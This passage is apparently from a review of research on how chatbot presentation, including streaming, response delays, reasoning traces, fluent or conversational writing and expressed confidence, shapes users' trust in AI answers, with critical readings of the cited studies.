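Still, the labels do not show that voters believed a particular claim less. They were optional, and people chose them along with their vote, so someone who had already picked the other answer may have used them to justify that choice. Votes do not measure accuracy either, since a visitor can vote for one of two correct answers. Many of the repeated prompts were simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, where a visitor can prefer one answer without doubting the other. The ten most common prompts supplied 62% of the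 answers studied.

The side-by-side layout also made the penalty larger. Visitors could give individual answers a thumbs-up, and did so 5.6% of the time when both answers were fresh. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. The smaller drop is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since most people use one chatbot at a time, but it still means about a quarter fewer thumbs-up for answers that appeared all at once.

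### When a streamed answer slows down

If people credit an answer for taking time, a streamed answer should do better when it takes longer. Chen and colleagues tested this in a second study of compar:IA, covering 324,029 conversations in which both answers were fresh. The median answer took 20 seconds to finish.

The researchers first estimated how long each model usually took to write an answer of a given length, and counted any extra time as slowness. Since the question itself could still affect this slowness, they also looked at how slow the same model was for other visitors that day. Congested servers slow everyone's answers, whatever they ask.

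Slower answers did not win more votes. When congestion doubled an answer's time, the 95% interval for the change in its chance of winning was −5.4 to +1.4 points, which rules out a large benefit from slowness but not a moderate disadvantage. When the analysis did not account for which model was on the left, slower answers did significantly worse. Among streamed answers, the last to finish had no advantage, so replays are unlikely to have lost merely because they finished first.

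Longer waits did make people less likely to ask a second question. About 23% of visitors asked one, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 points. Almost all of the drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth. The share hardly varied across the fastest eight tenths, which had median waits of 10 to 40 seconds.

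A vote cannot register this cost when both answers are slow. The visitor still picks the better of the two and then leaves.

People on compar:IA know that they are testing models, so Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free site where people used ChatGPT for whatever they wanted. People sent another message after 39% of the 4.4 million replies, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by roughly one percentage point. When the researchers considered only delays caused by congestion, the effect came mainly from older GPT-3.5 models and from replies later in a conversation. For GPT-4 and later models, that estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

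The result shows only that slow answers can lead people to ask a chatbot fewer questions. That doesn't measure trust, since someone may stop because the first answer was enough or because it was so bad that they gave up.

These findings seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' result that longer waits made a chatbot's responses seem more thoughtful. But their delays came only before the first word, whereas congestion lengthened the total time until the last word, usually for answers that already took many seconds. People might see a short pause before an answer as a sign of thought, even if they don't see a slow stream that way. They can also call an answer thoughtful without preferring it to another.

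Lavnikevich's text experiment, in which the wait made no clear difference to belief, conflicts less with these results. It varied the wait but not the display, since every answer appeared all at once. Buell and Norton's results and those from compar:IA both suggest that the display matters more than the wait.

### Visible effort or easier reading

There are two main explanations for why people prefer an answer that appears gradually. One is the effort heuristic. A streamed answer looks as though the model is working it out for this user, while one that appears all at once looks like a stock reply. The other is that text is easier to follow when it arrives at about reading speed. A full page that appears at once encourages skimming, and a reader who skims may well find the answer superficial, or think it incomplete because they missed part of it.

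Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, offer some support for easier reading. They had 297 people imagine writing a story or a business text, then watch an AI tool add a prepared passage. The passage appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or at 600 words per minute in backward or random order. The researchers randomly assigned passages to these display styles and predicted that the style would not affect how good people thought the text was.

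Presentation style affected perceived quality only slightly. People rated text highest for both quality and comfort when it appeared in normal order at 600 words per minute, a little faster than most people read. Presentation style accounted for about 19% of the variation in comfort but only 2% of the variation in perceived quality. Both figures partly reflect the backward and random styles, which no ordinary chatbot uses.

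If people had simply rewarded visible effort, the slowest text should have done best. Some participants did take slowness as a sign of effort. One wrote that slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which led to an assumption that the response was accurate. Others complained that it was slower than they could read. Annoyance at a very slow display may cancel any credit for effort.

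Jin and Gong reported in 2026 that people accept AI responses more readily when the text appears word by word instead of line by line, because they feel more immersed. This suggests that the effect comes from attention rather than effort. However, according to Chen and colleagues' summary, the advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content. Someone checking whether a food is safe with a new drug may therefore be influenced less by the word-by-word display than someone reading for pleasure.

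The compar:IA data cannot separate the two explanations. The penalty for replays was 48 points for answers above 1,500 characters, compared with 19 points for those under 300. The difference could be because a long block of text is hard to take in, or because a long answer seems to need more work. Chen and colleagues also found no clear trend when they used the length they expected for each answer instead of its actual length.

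The researchers propose an experiment to test whether people prefer unfolding text because it suggests effort or because it is easier to read. Everyone would get the same answer over the same length of time, with the text either unfolding at a readable pace or appearing mostly in a final burst. Half the readers would be told that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If this weakened the preference for unfolding text, perceived effort would be the likely cause of that preference; otherwise, easier reading would be. The distinction matters because text that is easier to follow might help people evaluate an answer, whereas an impression of effort only raises their opinion of it.

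### Messages that explain the timing

A chatbot can also describe its work in words. Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024), in *Explaining the Wait*, tested such messages with 194 people, who each watched a recorded conversation about astronomy. In half the recordings, the chatbot replied after about 0.3 seconds. In the other half, the delay depended on the length and complexity of the reply, and was nearly 4 seconds for a reply about supernovas. Half the recordings of each kind included a message before each reply. The instant chatbot wrote that it was searching its knowledge base for the best match, and the slower one wrote that it was using its latest AI model to generate an answer.

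The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot | Without message | With message |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.58 | 6.04 |
| Delayed | 5.91 | 5.81 |

The message raised trust in the instant chatbot by almost half a point and made no significant difference for the delayed one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people now expect a chatbot to take a moment to generate its reply, so only an instant reply needs explaining. That would fit the results from compar:IA, where stored answers that appeared instantly without explanation did badly.

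But the evidence is weak. The difference between the message's effects on the two chatbots was only just significant (*p* = 0.044), after the researchers removed three people with outlying trust scores. They also report that, without messages, people trusted the delayed chatbot significantly more than the instant one, but they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.09.

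The participants also never asked their own questions and had nothing to lose by trusting the chatbot. The messages were partly false, since the researchers had prepared all the replies in advance. A person who trusts a chatbot more after reading that it is searching a knowledge base has learned nothing about whether that particular answer is right.

### Showing the reasoning

Unlike a progress message, a reasoning trace appears to show the steps that led to the answer, so a reader might find a mistake in them. But a trace may also persuade people just by looking like careful work, and it may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

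The participants were high school graduates who judged AI answers to math, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They were meant to know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the problem and the answer, and the second also saw the model's full reasoning trace. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the largest AI companies show their users. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which a different model argued that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

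The table gives results in percent. "False trust" is Palod and colleagues' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It differs from over-reliance, shown under "Wrong answers accepted".

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
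| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer. This contradicts their claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. But people in the other groups knew no more, so this account implies that the explanations helped.

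The claim does not hold for over-reliance on traces either, because a trace changed the share of wrong answers people accepted by no more than two percentage points. People accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without one. The paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures, which are calculated slightly differently, imply that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers with no explanation, 55% with a trace, 58% with a one-sided explanation and 47% with a two-sided one.

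Traces raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 points. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that they are "persuasive but not informative", because if traces only persuaded, people should have accepted more wrong answers too. A simple measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. It was 6 points with no explanation, 16 with a one-sided explanation and 21 with either a trace or a two-sided explanation. Yet Palod and colleagues describe two-sided explanations as the only kind that genuinely improved this ability.

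These differences may be partly chance, since each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The paper's significance tests all involve the two-sided explanation, so none compares a trace with no explanation. A rough calculation from the reported counts gives a 95% interval of −14 to +14 points for a trace's effect on accepting wrong answers, and about +2 to +28 points for its effect on accepting right ones. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made several judgments. The study therefore cannot show whether traces increase over-reliance, but it gives some evidence that they help people recognize right answers.

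The evidence for two-sided explanations is also weaker than it looks. In the main statistical model, people judged answers more accurately with them than with no explanation (*p* = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than with one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.017). But they did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than with no explanation (*p* = 0.156). These were among 12 tests on people's judgments, with no correction for multiple testing. When Palod and colleagues compared the groups more simply, the intervals for both significant differences included zero.

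It is not clear why a two-sided explanation would help people notice errors specifically. The model that wrote the explanations had to argue both sides whether or not the answer was right. For one correct answer, it argued against the answer by listing possible calculation mistakes, none of which the answer contained. People in this study who saw two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Unless the difference is noise, general skepticism caused by objections like these cannot fully explain it.

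The usefulness of each kind of explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. When half the answers were wrong, people judged about 60% of them correctly with either traces or two-sided explanations. If 90% of the answers were right and people accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would judge about 72% correctly with traces, 66% with two-sided explanations and 59% with no explanation. All three groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer. Real users would probably accept more answers from a more reliable system, but a study with 50% errors cannot show which explanation a chatbot that is usually right should offer.

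Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, even though another model had written them afterward, and for only 57% of the actual traces. The reported figures imply that when participants found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they did not, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. A trace that seemed to make sense may have made participants less critical, or those who had already decided that an answer was right may have been more inclined to call its trace helpful.

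## Ease of reading and the sense that something is true

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted most of the wrong answers whose reasoning traces they found helpful. Perhaps an easy-to-follow trace makes an answer feel true. Psychologists have studied that feeling since the 1970s, mainly with trivia statements, and their results are a large part of why researchers suspect that smooth AI writing misleads people. Whether the results apply to chatbots is much less certain.

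"Fluency" can refer to the reader's ease (processing fluency), to the quality of the text (linguistic fluency) or to speech without stumbles or long pauses. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about subletting and gets this reply: "Save as clause 4 otherwise provides, the landlord's consent, if not sooner refused in writing, takes effect on the expiry of twenty-eight days." The sentence is linguistically fluent because its grammar is perfect and a lawyer would find nothing odd in it, but most tenants would have to read it twice. "No answer in 28 days mean yes" has a grammatical mistake but takes almost no effort to read. A voice assistant could read the first reply aloud without stumbling, but the tenant would understand it no better.

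Processing fluency depends on the reader as well as the text. A lawyer, for example, would easily read a legal clause that other people might find hard. Schwarz (2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of making out what is on the page, from the ease of understanding what it means. Dark print helps readers make out the text, and common words help them understand it.

### How ease could pass for truth

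Sentences can feel easy or hard to read, and people often don't notice why. A sentence might be easy to read because they have seen it before, because the print is clear, or because the claim fits what they already know. Someone wondering whether the claim is true may take this ease as a sign that it is familiar or true, even if the ease comes only from clear print, which is no evidence for the claim.

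If this account is right, people should stop treating difficulty as evidence once they notice an irrelevant cause for it. Oppenheimer tested this in 2006, in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. Students read application essays, some of which had ordinary words replaced with longer synonyms. The long words made the writer seem less intelligent. A hard-to-read font had the same effect on another text, although the words stayed the same. But when the page had obviously come from a printer low on toner, students overcorrected for the difficulty and judged the writer more favorably than students who read a clear copy did.

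Oppenheimer's students judged the writer, though, and a reader can think a writer is clever without believing a particular claim. Most research on belief in claims has used repetition instead.

### Repeated statements

In 1977, Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate how likely various statements were to be true, and again two and four weeks later. Each later list mixed statements from the first session with new ones. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Ratings rose for both true and false statements, so repetition increased belief without helping people tell the two apart. *That’s just like, your opinion, man*, a study of the same effect with opinions, quotes one of the false statements: "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies."

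People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. Researchers can compare a statement's ratings at the first and second encounters, or compare repeated statements with new ones in the same session. Across 51 studies, the first method gave an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations and the second about 0.5.

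A larger review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat smaller effect. It combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. There were signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature, and the estimate after correcting for this was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, repeating an average statement would raise its truth rating from the 50th percentile of new statements to about the 64th.

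The effect of repetition on belief varies widely between settings. The estimates by Ye and colleagues imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.45 across settings, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, repetition would do nothing or even reduce belief in roughly a fifth of settings. For example, repetition does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements. In one experiment, explicitly labelling a claim "false" removed the effect, although labelling it as disputed by fact-checkers made little difference.

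Participants in many of these experiments had nothing at stake, but the effect has also appeared when researchers paid people for accuracy. The lack of stakes is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that the findings apply to a man deciding what to drink with his heart medication.

In 2015, Fazio and colleagues found that people rated false statements as more true if they had seen them earlier, even when they could pick the right answer on a later test. One such statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. A higher rating is not the same as full belief, since someone can move from "definitely false" to "probably false". Still, the result shows that ease of reading can affect people's judgment even when they know enough to judge the statement without it.

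Fazio and colleagues explained this with a model in which people consult their knowledge only when they do not rely on ease. In the alternative model, people try their knowledge first and fall back on ease when that knowledge fails. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that the two models fit about equally well. This result does not undermine the finding that repetition can sway people who know the answer, but the claim that people rely on ease first needs other evidence.

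### Is it reasonable to believe what is repeated?

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a 2025 preprint, argues that it is reasonable to believe statements more when they are repeated. In its formal model, this makes people's beliefs more accurate when a source is usually truthful but sometimes makes errors.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Take a yes-or-no claim that is as likely to be true as false, and a source that gets 90% of such claims right. After hearing the source assert the claim once, a listener should be 90% sure of it. If the source then works out the answer afresh, with an independent chance of error, and asserts the claim again, the probability becomes

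0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99.

If the second statement merely copies the first, the probability stays at 0.90. A chatbot that gives the same answer twice probably falls somewhere between the two cases, because it generates the answer anew but can easily make the same mistake again.

Repetition also does more than make reading easier, which limits what these experiments can show about smooth writing. *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (Unkelbach and Stahl, 2009) separates the automatic influence of ease from deliberate recollection. A person might remember seeing a claim before and reasonably count that in its favor. Ye and colleagues describe another possibility, the referential theory, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. Whether someone believes the statement then depends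 on how coherently it fits with what is in memory. Polished writing would not give that benefit to an answer someone is reading for the first time.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* tried to separate some of these influences by timing people's responses. The study used a diffusion model, which treats a judgment as a running tally of noisy evidence that ends when it reaches "true" or "false." Repetition could make the tally start nearer to "true" or move toward it faster. If the evidence favors neither side, a tally that starts 55% of the way from "false" to "true" will end at "true" 55% of the time.

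People read repeated items faster and leaned toward "true" from the start. They accumulated evidence for an answer faster only when the researchers counted reading time as part of the decision. The effect therefore seems to come partly from easier reading and partly from a general readiness to say "true."

### Clear print

Changing how a sentence looks is a cleaner test, because it changes how easy the sentence is to read without giving people anything to remember. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half the statements named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see.

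Students called the harder-to-see statements true about half the time, the rate expected by chance. They called the easy-to-see ones true significantly more often than that. Clear print made students more likely to answer "true", but this does not mean it made them more accurate.

The effect was very small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Assuming a bell curve as before, that would move an average statement from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The effect of repetition is roughly three times as large, which again suggests that repetition works partly through something other than ease.

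Even the small effect may depend on contrast with earlier statements. According to the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, described in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, a clear statement seems truer mainly when it follows several unclear ones, because the sudden ease is surprising. Repetition similarly has a larger effect when people judge repeated statements mixed with new ones than when they judge only repeated ones.

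If a chatbot's answers are all equally clear and polished, none of them is surprisingly easy to read, so ease of reading might do little to make one answer more believable than another. It could still make the chatbot's answers more believable than a badly written web page.

The related claim that hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully has held up less well. In a well-known 2007 experiment, people did better on trick math questions when the font was hard to read. But in 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. These studies tested reasoning and did not directly test whether clear print makes a claim seem true. Still, their combined result is a reason not to expect a hard-to-read font to help people catch a chatbot's mistakes.

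### Learning that easy means false

If people treat ease of reading as a cue to truth because easy-to-read statements have usually been true, they should be able to learn the opposite, and Unkelbach showed in 2007 that they can. Participants first judged statements shown in clear or faint colors and learned after each one whether it was true. For some participants, the clear statements were false. When these participants later judged new statements, they believed the clear ones less than the faint ones.

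In terms of Brunswik's lens model, the participants changed the weight they gave a cue after learning its validity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ease simply feels like truth. The effect looks more like a learned inference that people make without noticing.

Researchers disagree about how far the lesson spreads. In another of Unkelbach's experiments, people who had learned to distrust clear print also came to distrust repeated statements, though their training had not involved repetition. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that a reversal learned with color contrast did not carry over to repetition. People in their experiments also had more trouble learning that repeated statements were false than learning that clearly printed ones were.

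If Silva and colleagues are right, a person could learn to discount one kind of ease but remain influenced by another. Someone wary of confident, glossy advertising copy might still be swayed by a chatbot's plain, friendly prose. Unlike Unkelbach's participants, chatbot users rarely get the correct answer after each judgment.

### An eloquent chatbot that gets Tolkien wrong

*Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, a 2026 experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, compared four versions of a chatbot using dialogues about *The Lord of the Rings*. The chatbot's language had either high or low fluency, and its answers either did or did not contain hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model generates as though they were fact.

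Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The two systems differed in both style and accuracy, so the eloquent one could have gained as much from its style as it lost from its errors. The comparison therefore does not show that good writing hides mistakes.

The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show three situations that would all produce the same headline.

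| Version of the chatbot | Readers penalize errors in either style | Eloquence hides errors | Neither style nor errors matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloquent, correct | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Eloquent, wrong | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Curt, correct | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Curt, wrong | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

In every column, the eloquent chatbot that is wrong scores the same as the curt one that is right. In the first column, readers take a full point off for errors however well the chatbot writes, so they may have caught every mistake and still enjoyed the prose. In the second, they take points off for errors only when the chatbot is curt. Only this second pattern would show that eloquence stops people from noticing mistakes. To tell the columns apart, researchers have to check whether errors lower the eloquent chatbot's score by less than the curt one's.

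Even the first column would be a problem for someone choosing between chatbots, since a company could make up for wrong answers by improving the style, and a buyer couldn't tell from the overall ratings. But someone reading a single answer needs to know whether style makes a false claim more believable, and a rating of the whole system is only indirect evidence about that.

The subject also matters. Some people know Tolkien's books well enough to check the answers from memory, while others, like the man with the heart drug, could go only by how the chatbot wrote. An average over both groups might hide a large effect on the second. On the other hand, a mistake about Tolkien's books harms nobody, so even readers who had doubts had little reason to mark the chatbot down.

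The eloquent version also may not have been easier to read. Curt answers are short, so they usually take less effort. If a person asks who carried the ring to Mordor, "Frodo" is a very easy answer to read. An eloquent paragraph about Frodo's burden may be more pleasant and may seem to come from a better-informed source, but it is longer. If ease were all that mattered, the curt chatbot might well have had the advantage.

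### A friendly health assistant

People might also mistake a conversational style for accuracy. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Mengqi Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people who thought they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. (A different Liao co-wrote *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* with Sundar.) Each participant picked a question from a set list, and the assistant gave a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

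People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic," their term for the belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational assistant seems less like a machine, so people apply that belief to it less.

The explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect. The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was, but they could only measure how mechanical people thought it was. Someone who found the answer convincing for another reason might have judged the assistant less mechanical as a result.

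Because every answer was false, the experiment also cannot show whether style made people worse at telling true answers from false ones. A conversational style might raise belief in correct health advice by just as much. It would then reduce under-reliance as well as increase over-reliance, although accepting a single error, such as using ginger in place of chemotherapy, could do enormous harm.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some had no way to check, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check before going on, and some could click it if they wished. Combining these four conditions with the two styles gave eight groups of about 60 people each. The icon alone made no difference, but people who clicked the button found the information less credible. Nearly half of those who could choose to check did so.

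People who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, which could explain some of the difference between them and the rest. The required check does not have this problem, because the people who had to click were chosen at random.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and varied how polite the chatbot was. People were less susceptible to hallucinations when it was polite. This study tested politeness in a quiz rather than a conversational manner in a health consultation, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other. Together, they show that people do not always accept more of a chatbot's errors when it sounds nicer.

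### Evaluators who let mistakes pass

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how people judge longer answers when they are trying to be critical. Three evaluators rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them. Over three rounds, 23 prompts produced 92 answers. Two analysts also rated the answers, then reviewed the evaluators' scores and comments.

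The evaluators often missed problems, or noticed them and gave a good score anyway. One prompt was a request for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossoms, with travel possible only in mid-May. Le Chat suggested three cherry blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms are usually over by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information. They also tended to give more credit to answers with many references, even when some links were broken or barely relevant.

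Oliveira and colleagues conclude that people become less able to recognize errors as answers become more fluent and plausible, but their study cannot establish this. They did not vary fluency while keeping the errors the same, or measure it separately from the evaluators' overall impressions. The prompts and rating forms changed from round to round, so harder questions or tiredness could have caused a drop in vigilance. All three evaluators also belonged to the research team.

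Some of the mistakes are also debatable. In the third round, the researchers asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed things UNESCO had done in the field. No evaluator objected to the list, and the researchers count this as a failure. But a reader could reasonably think Gemini had answered the question and added some background.

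The study does document a liking for answers that look thorough. One evaluator marked down an answer that the researchers considered clear and complete, commenting that "the data is not fully justified as the response is too brief." Asked about the rights of bus passengers whose trip is delayed, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat wrote 386. The researchers warn that length and references like Gemini's can create "an illusion of validity." But 1,551 words on bus delays do not feel easy to read, so if evaluators reward answers like that, they are probably rewarding apparent knowledge or effort rather than ease of reading.

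### An easy text or a good writer?

Polished writing could therefore make people believe an AI answer in two ways. Readers may find the text easy to take in and mistake that ease for truth. They may also notice that the text is well written and infer that whoever or whatever wrote it is competent. The second is an ordinary judgment about a source, which readers can make even when the text is hard to read.

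The trivia experiments test whether ease of reading makes a statement seem true. Reber and Schwarz changed only the color of a sentence, which has no bearing on how much its writer knows. The chatbot results can be explained at least as well by people's impressions of the source. An eloquent chatbot can seem more knowledgeable than a curt one, a conversational assistant can seem less like a machine, and a long answer with many references can look like an expert's work. None of these three studies shows that the answers people preferred were easier to process.

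Ease of reading can also affect how readers judge the source. Oppenheimer's students found long words hard to read and concluded that the writer was less intelligent. But ease of reading and the impression of the source can also affect belief in opposite ways. A chatbot that uses technical terms may seem more expert to a patient who finds the answer harder to follow, and the patient could end up believing the answer either more or less.

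The size of the effect on a single answer is just as uncertain. If chatbot answers worked like statements in clear print, the expected shift would be about a tenth of a standard deviation, and perhaps less among answers that are all equally smooth. The effect could be larger if readers infer competence from smooth writing. That inference could be strong when a reader knows nothing else about the source, and it could disappear once the reader learns that the same model writes equally well when it is wrong.

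Telling readers that software had polished the wording would not show which explanation is right, because readers should believe the answer less under either one. Those who had mistaken ease of reading for truth would now know where the ease came from, and those who had inferred competence from the style would know that the style was no evidence of it.

A better test would separate ease of reading from correct grammar, as the two replies about subletting do. Researchers could write each answer once in flawless but dense prose and once in simple words with a few grammatical mistakes, and time how long people take to read it. Half the answers in each version should be wrong. People who rely on ease of reading should believe "No answer in 28 days mean yes" more than the clause about the landlord's consent, while people who are judging the writer should believe the clause more, even if they find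 it hard to understand.

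## Answers that sound sure or hesitant

How sure an answer sounds is a separate cue from how well it reads. A chatbot's answer can be in simple, flawless English and still include a warning that it may be wrong.

Expressed confidence also differs from the model's internal confidence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the answer that a man on a heart drug should avoid grapefruit juice. It might write "You should avoid grapefruit juice" or "I'm not sure, but it may be best to avoid grapefruit juice." The first sentence expresses much more confidence than the second, although the internal confidence is 0.6 in both cases. Neither the probability nor the wording determines whether the advice is correct.

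Steyvers and colleagues give an invented example in which a model picks a wrong answer and assigns it a probability of only 0.46, yet its explanation leaves the reader 95% sure the answer is right.

### Believing the surer speaker

When people know nothing else about two speakers, they tend to believe the one who sounds surer. Price and Stone named this the confidence heuristic in 2004 (cited in Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013, *Cheap talk and credibility*). People who sound sure are often right, so the habit has some basis, but the link between sounding sure and being right is weak in many studies and absent in some.

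People may trust confident speakers as a shortcut, without thinking about it. Or they may assume that speakers are well calibrated, meaning that speakers sound sure only when they have good reason to be. Under both accounts, people should believe the more confident speaker when they don't know who has been right before. The accounts differ once a confident speaker turns out to be wrong, because people who had assumed good calibration should then stop believing that speaker.

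In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested whether people find confident witnesses more credible. The Psychologist describes one experiment in which people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney similarly found in two more witness experiments that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed.

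Comparing a speaker's confidence with their accuracy may take more thought than noticing either one. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds use both cues, but only adults discredit a speaker whose confidence doesn't match the facts.

### When confident errors come to light

Sah and colleagues asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each estimate, a fictional advisor suggested a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be right. Some advisors were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, each advisor was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight every time. The table shows participants' later ratings of the advisor's credibility, out of 5.

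| Advisor | About 95% confident | About 30% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the advisors who were right and hurt those who were wrong, which is reasonable. If errors are independent, a well-calibrated advisor who is 95% sure each time would be wrong five times in a row about once in 3 million (0.05⁵), while one who is 30% sure would be about once in six (0.7⁵). Five straight errors are therefore strong evidence that the confident advisor is poorly calibrated, but they are unsurprising from the hesitant one.

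However, the larger penalty for confident errors than for hesitant ones appeared only in participants' trust in the advisor. Sah and colleagues also measured reliance, or how far participants moved their estimates toward the advice. Accuracy had a large effect on reliance, but confidence had no significant effect, even when the advisor had been wrong.

A second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the advisor was. Without feedback, people moved 93% of the way toward a confident advisor's estimate and 60% of the way toward a hesitant one's. The advisor's accuracy made no difference, since participants had no way of knowing it.

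Other participants could buy feedback before each of five photographs with one of the lottery tickets they were trying to win. They also followed confident advisors more, moving 77% of the way toward the advice, compared with 54% for hesitant advisors. Confidence also made them less likely to seek feedback that could have shown that the confidence was unjustified. They bought feedback on confident advisors 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for hesitant ones.

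Chatbot users are usually in one of these last two situations, and a sure-sounding answer gives them less reason to check. If the man with the heart drug discovers a mistake weeks later, he may not remember how sure the chatbot sounded.

### Hesitation in a voice

A speaker can also sound unsure without using any words of doubt. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) examined whether listeners pick up on pauses and tone of voice when someone answers a question. In-Mind's *When conversations flow* summarizes their finding that people seem more knowledgeable when they answer at once, and less so when they say "uh" or "um" or stay silent a moment too long.

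Hesitation is some evidence that a human speaker is unsure. Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, cite earlier research showing that speakers say "uh" and "um" when they are unsure of their answers. But hesitation can have other causes. *The Role of Fillers* (2010) notes that listeners also take it as a sign that the speaker is uncomfortable with the topic or is about to mention something hard to describe. A pharmacist who says "um" before the name of an enzyme may know what it does and be looking for a simple way to explain it.

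An "um" in a synthetic voice may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Developers can add fillers to every answer to make the voice sound natural. Listeners who interpret them as they would a person's would then doubt right and wrong answers alike.

In Lavnikevich's experiment with a synthetic voice, six seconds of silence made little difference to listeners' belief, but the experiment did not test fillers such as "um". A filler might matter more, because a listener can blame silence on a slow connection.

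### Sure wording and long explanations

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge a language model from its explanations alone. They showed 122 people answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 answers with the model's usual explanations and estimated the probability that each was correct.

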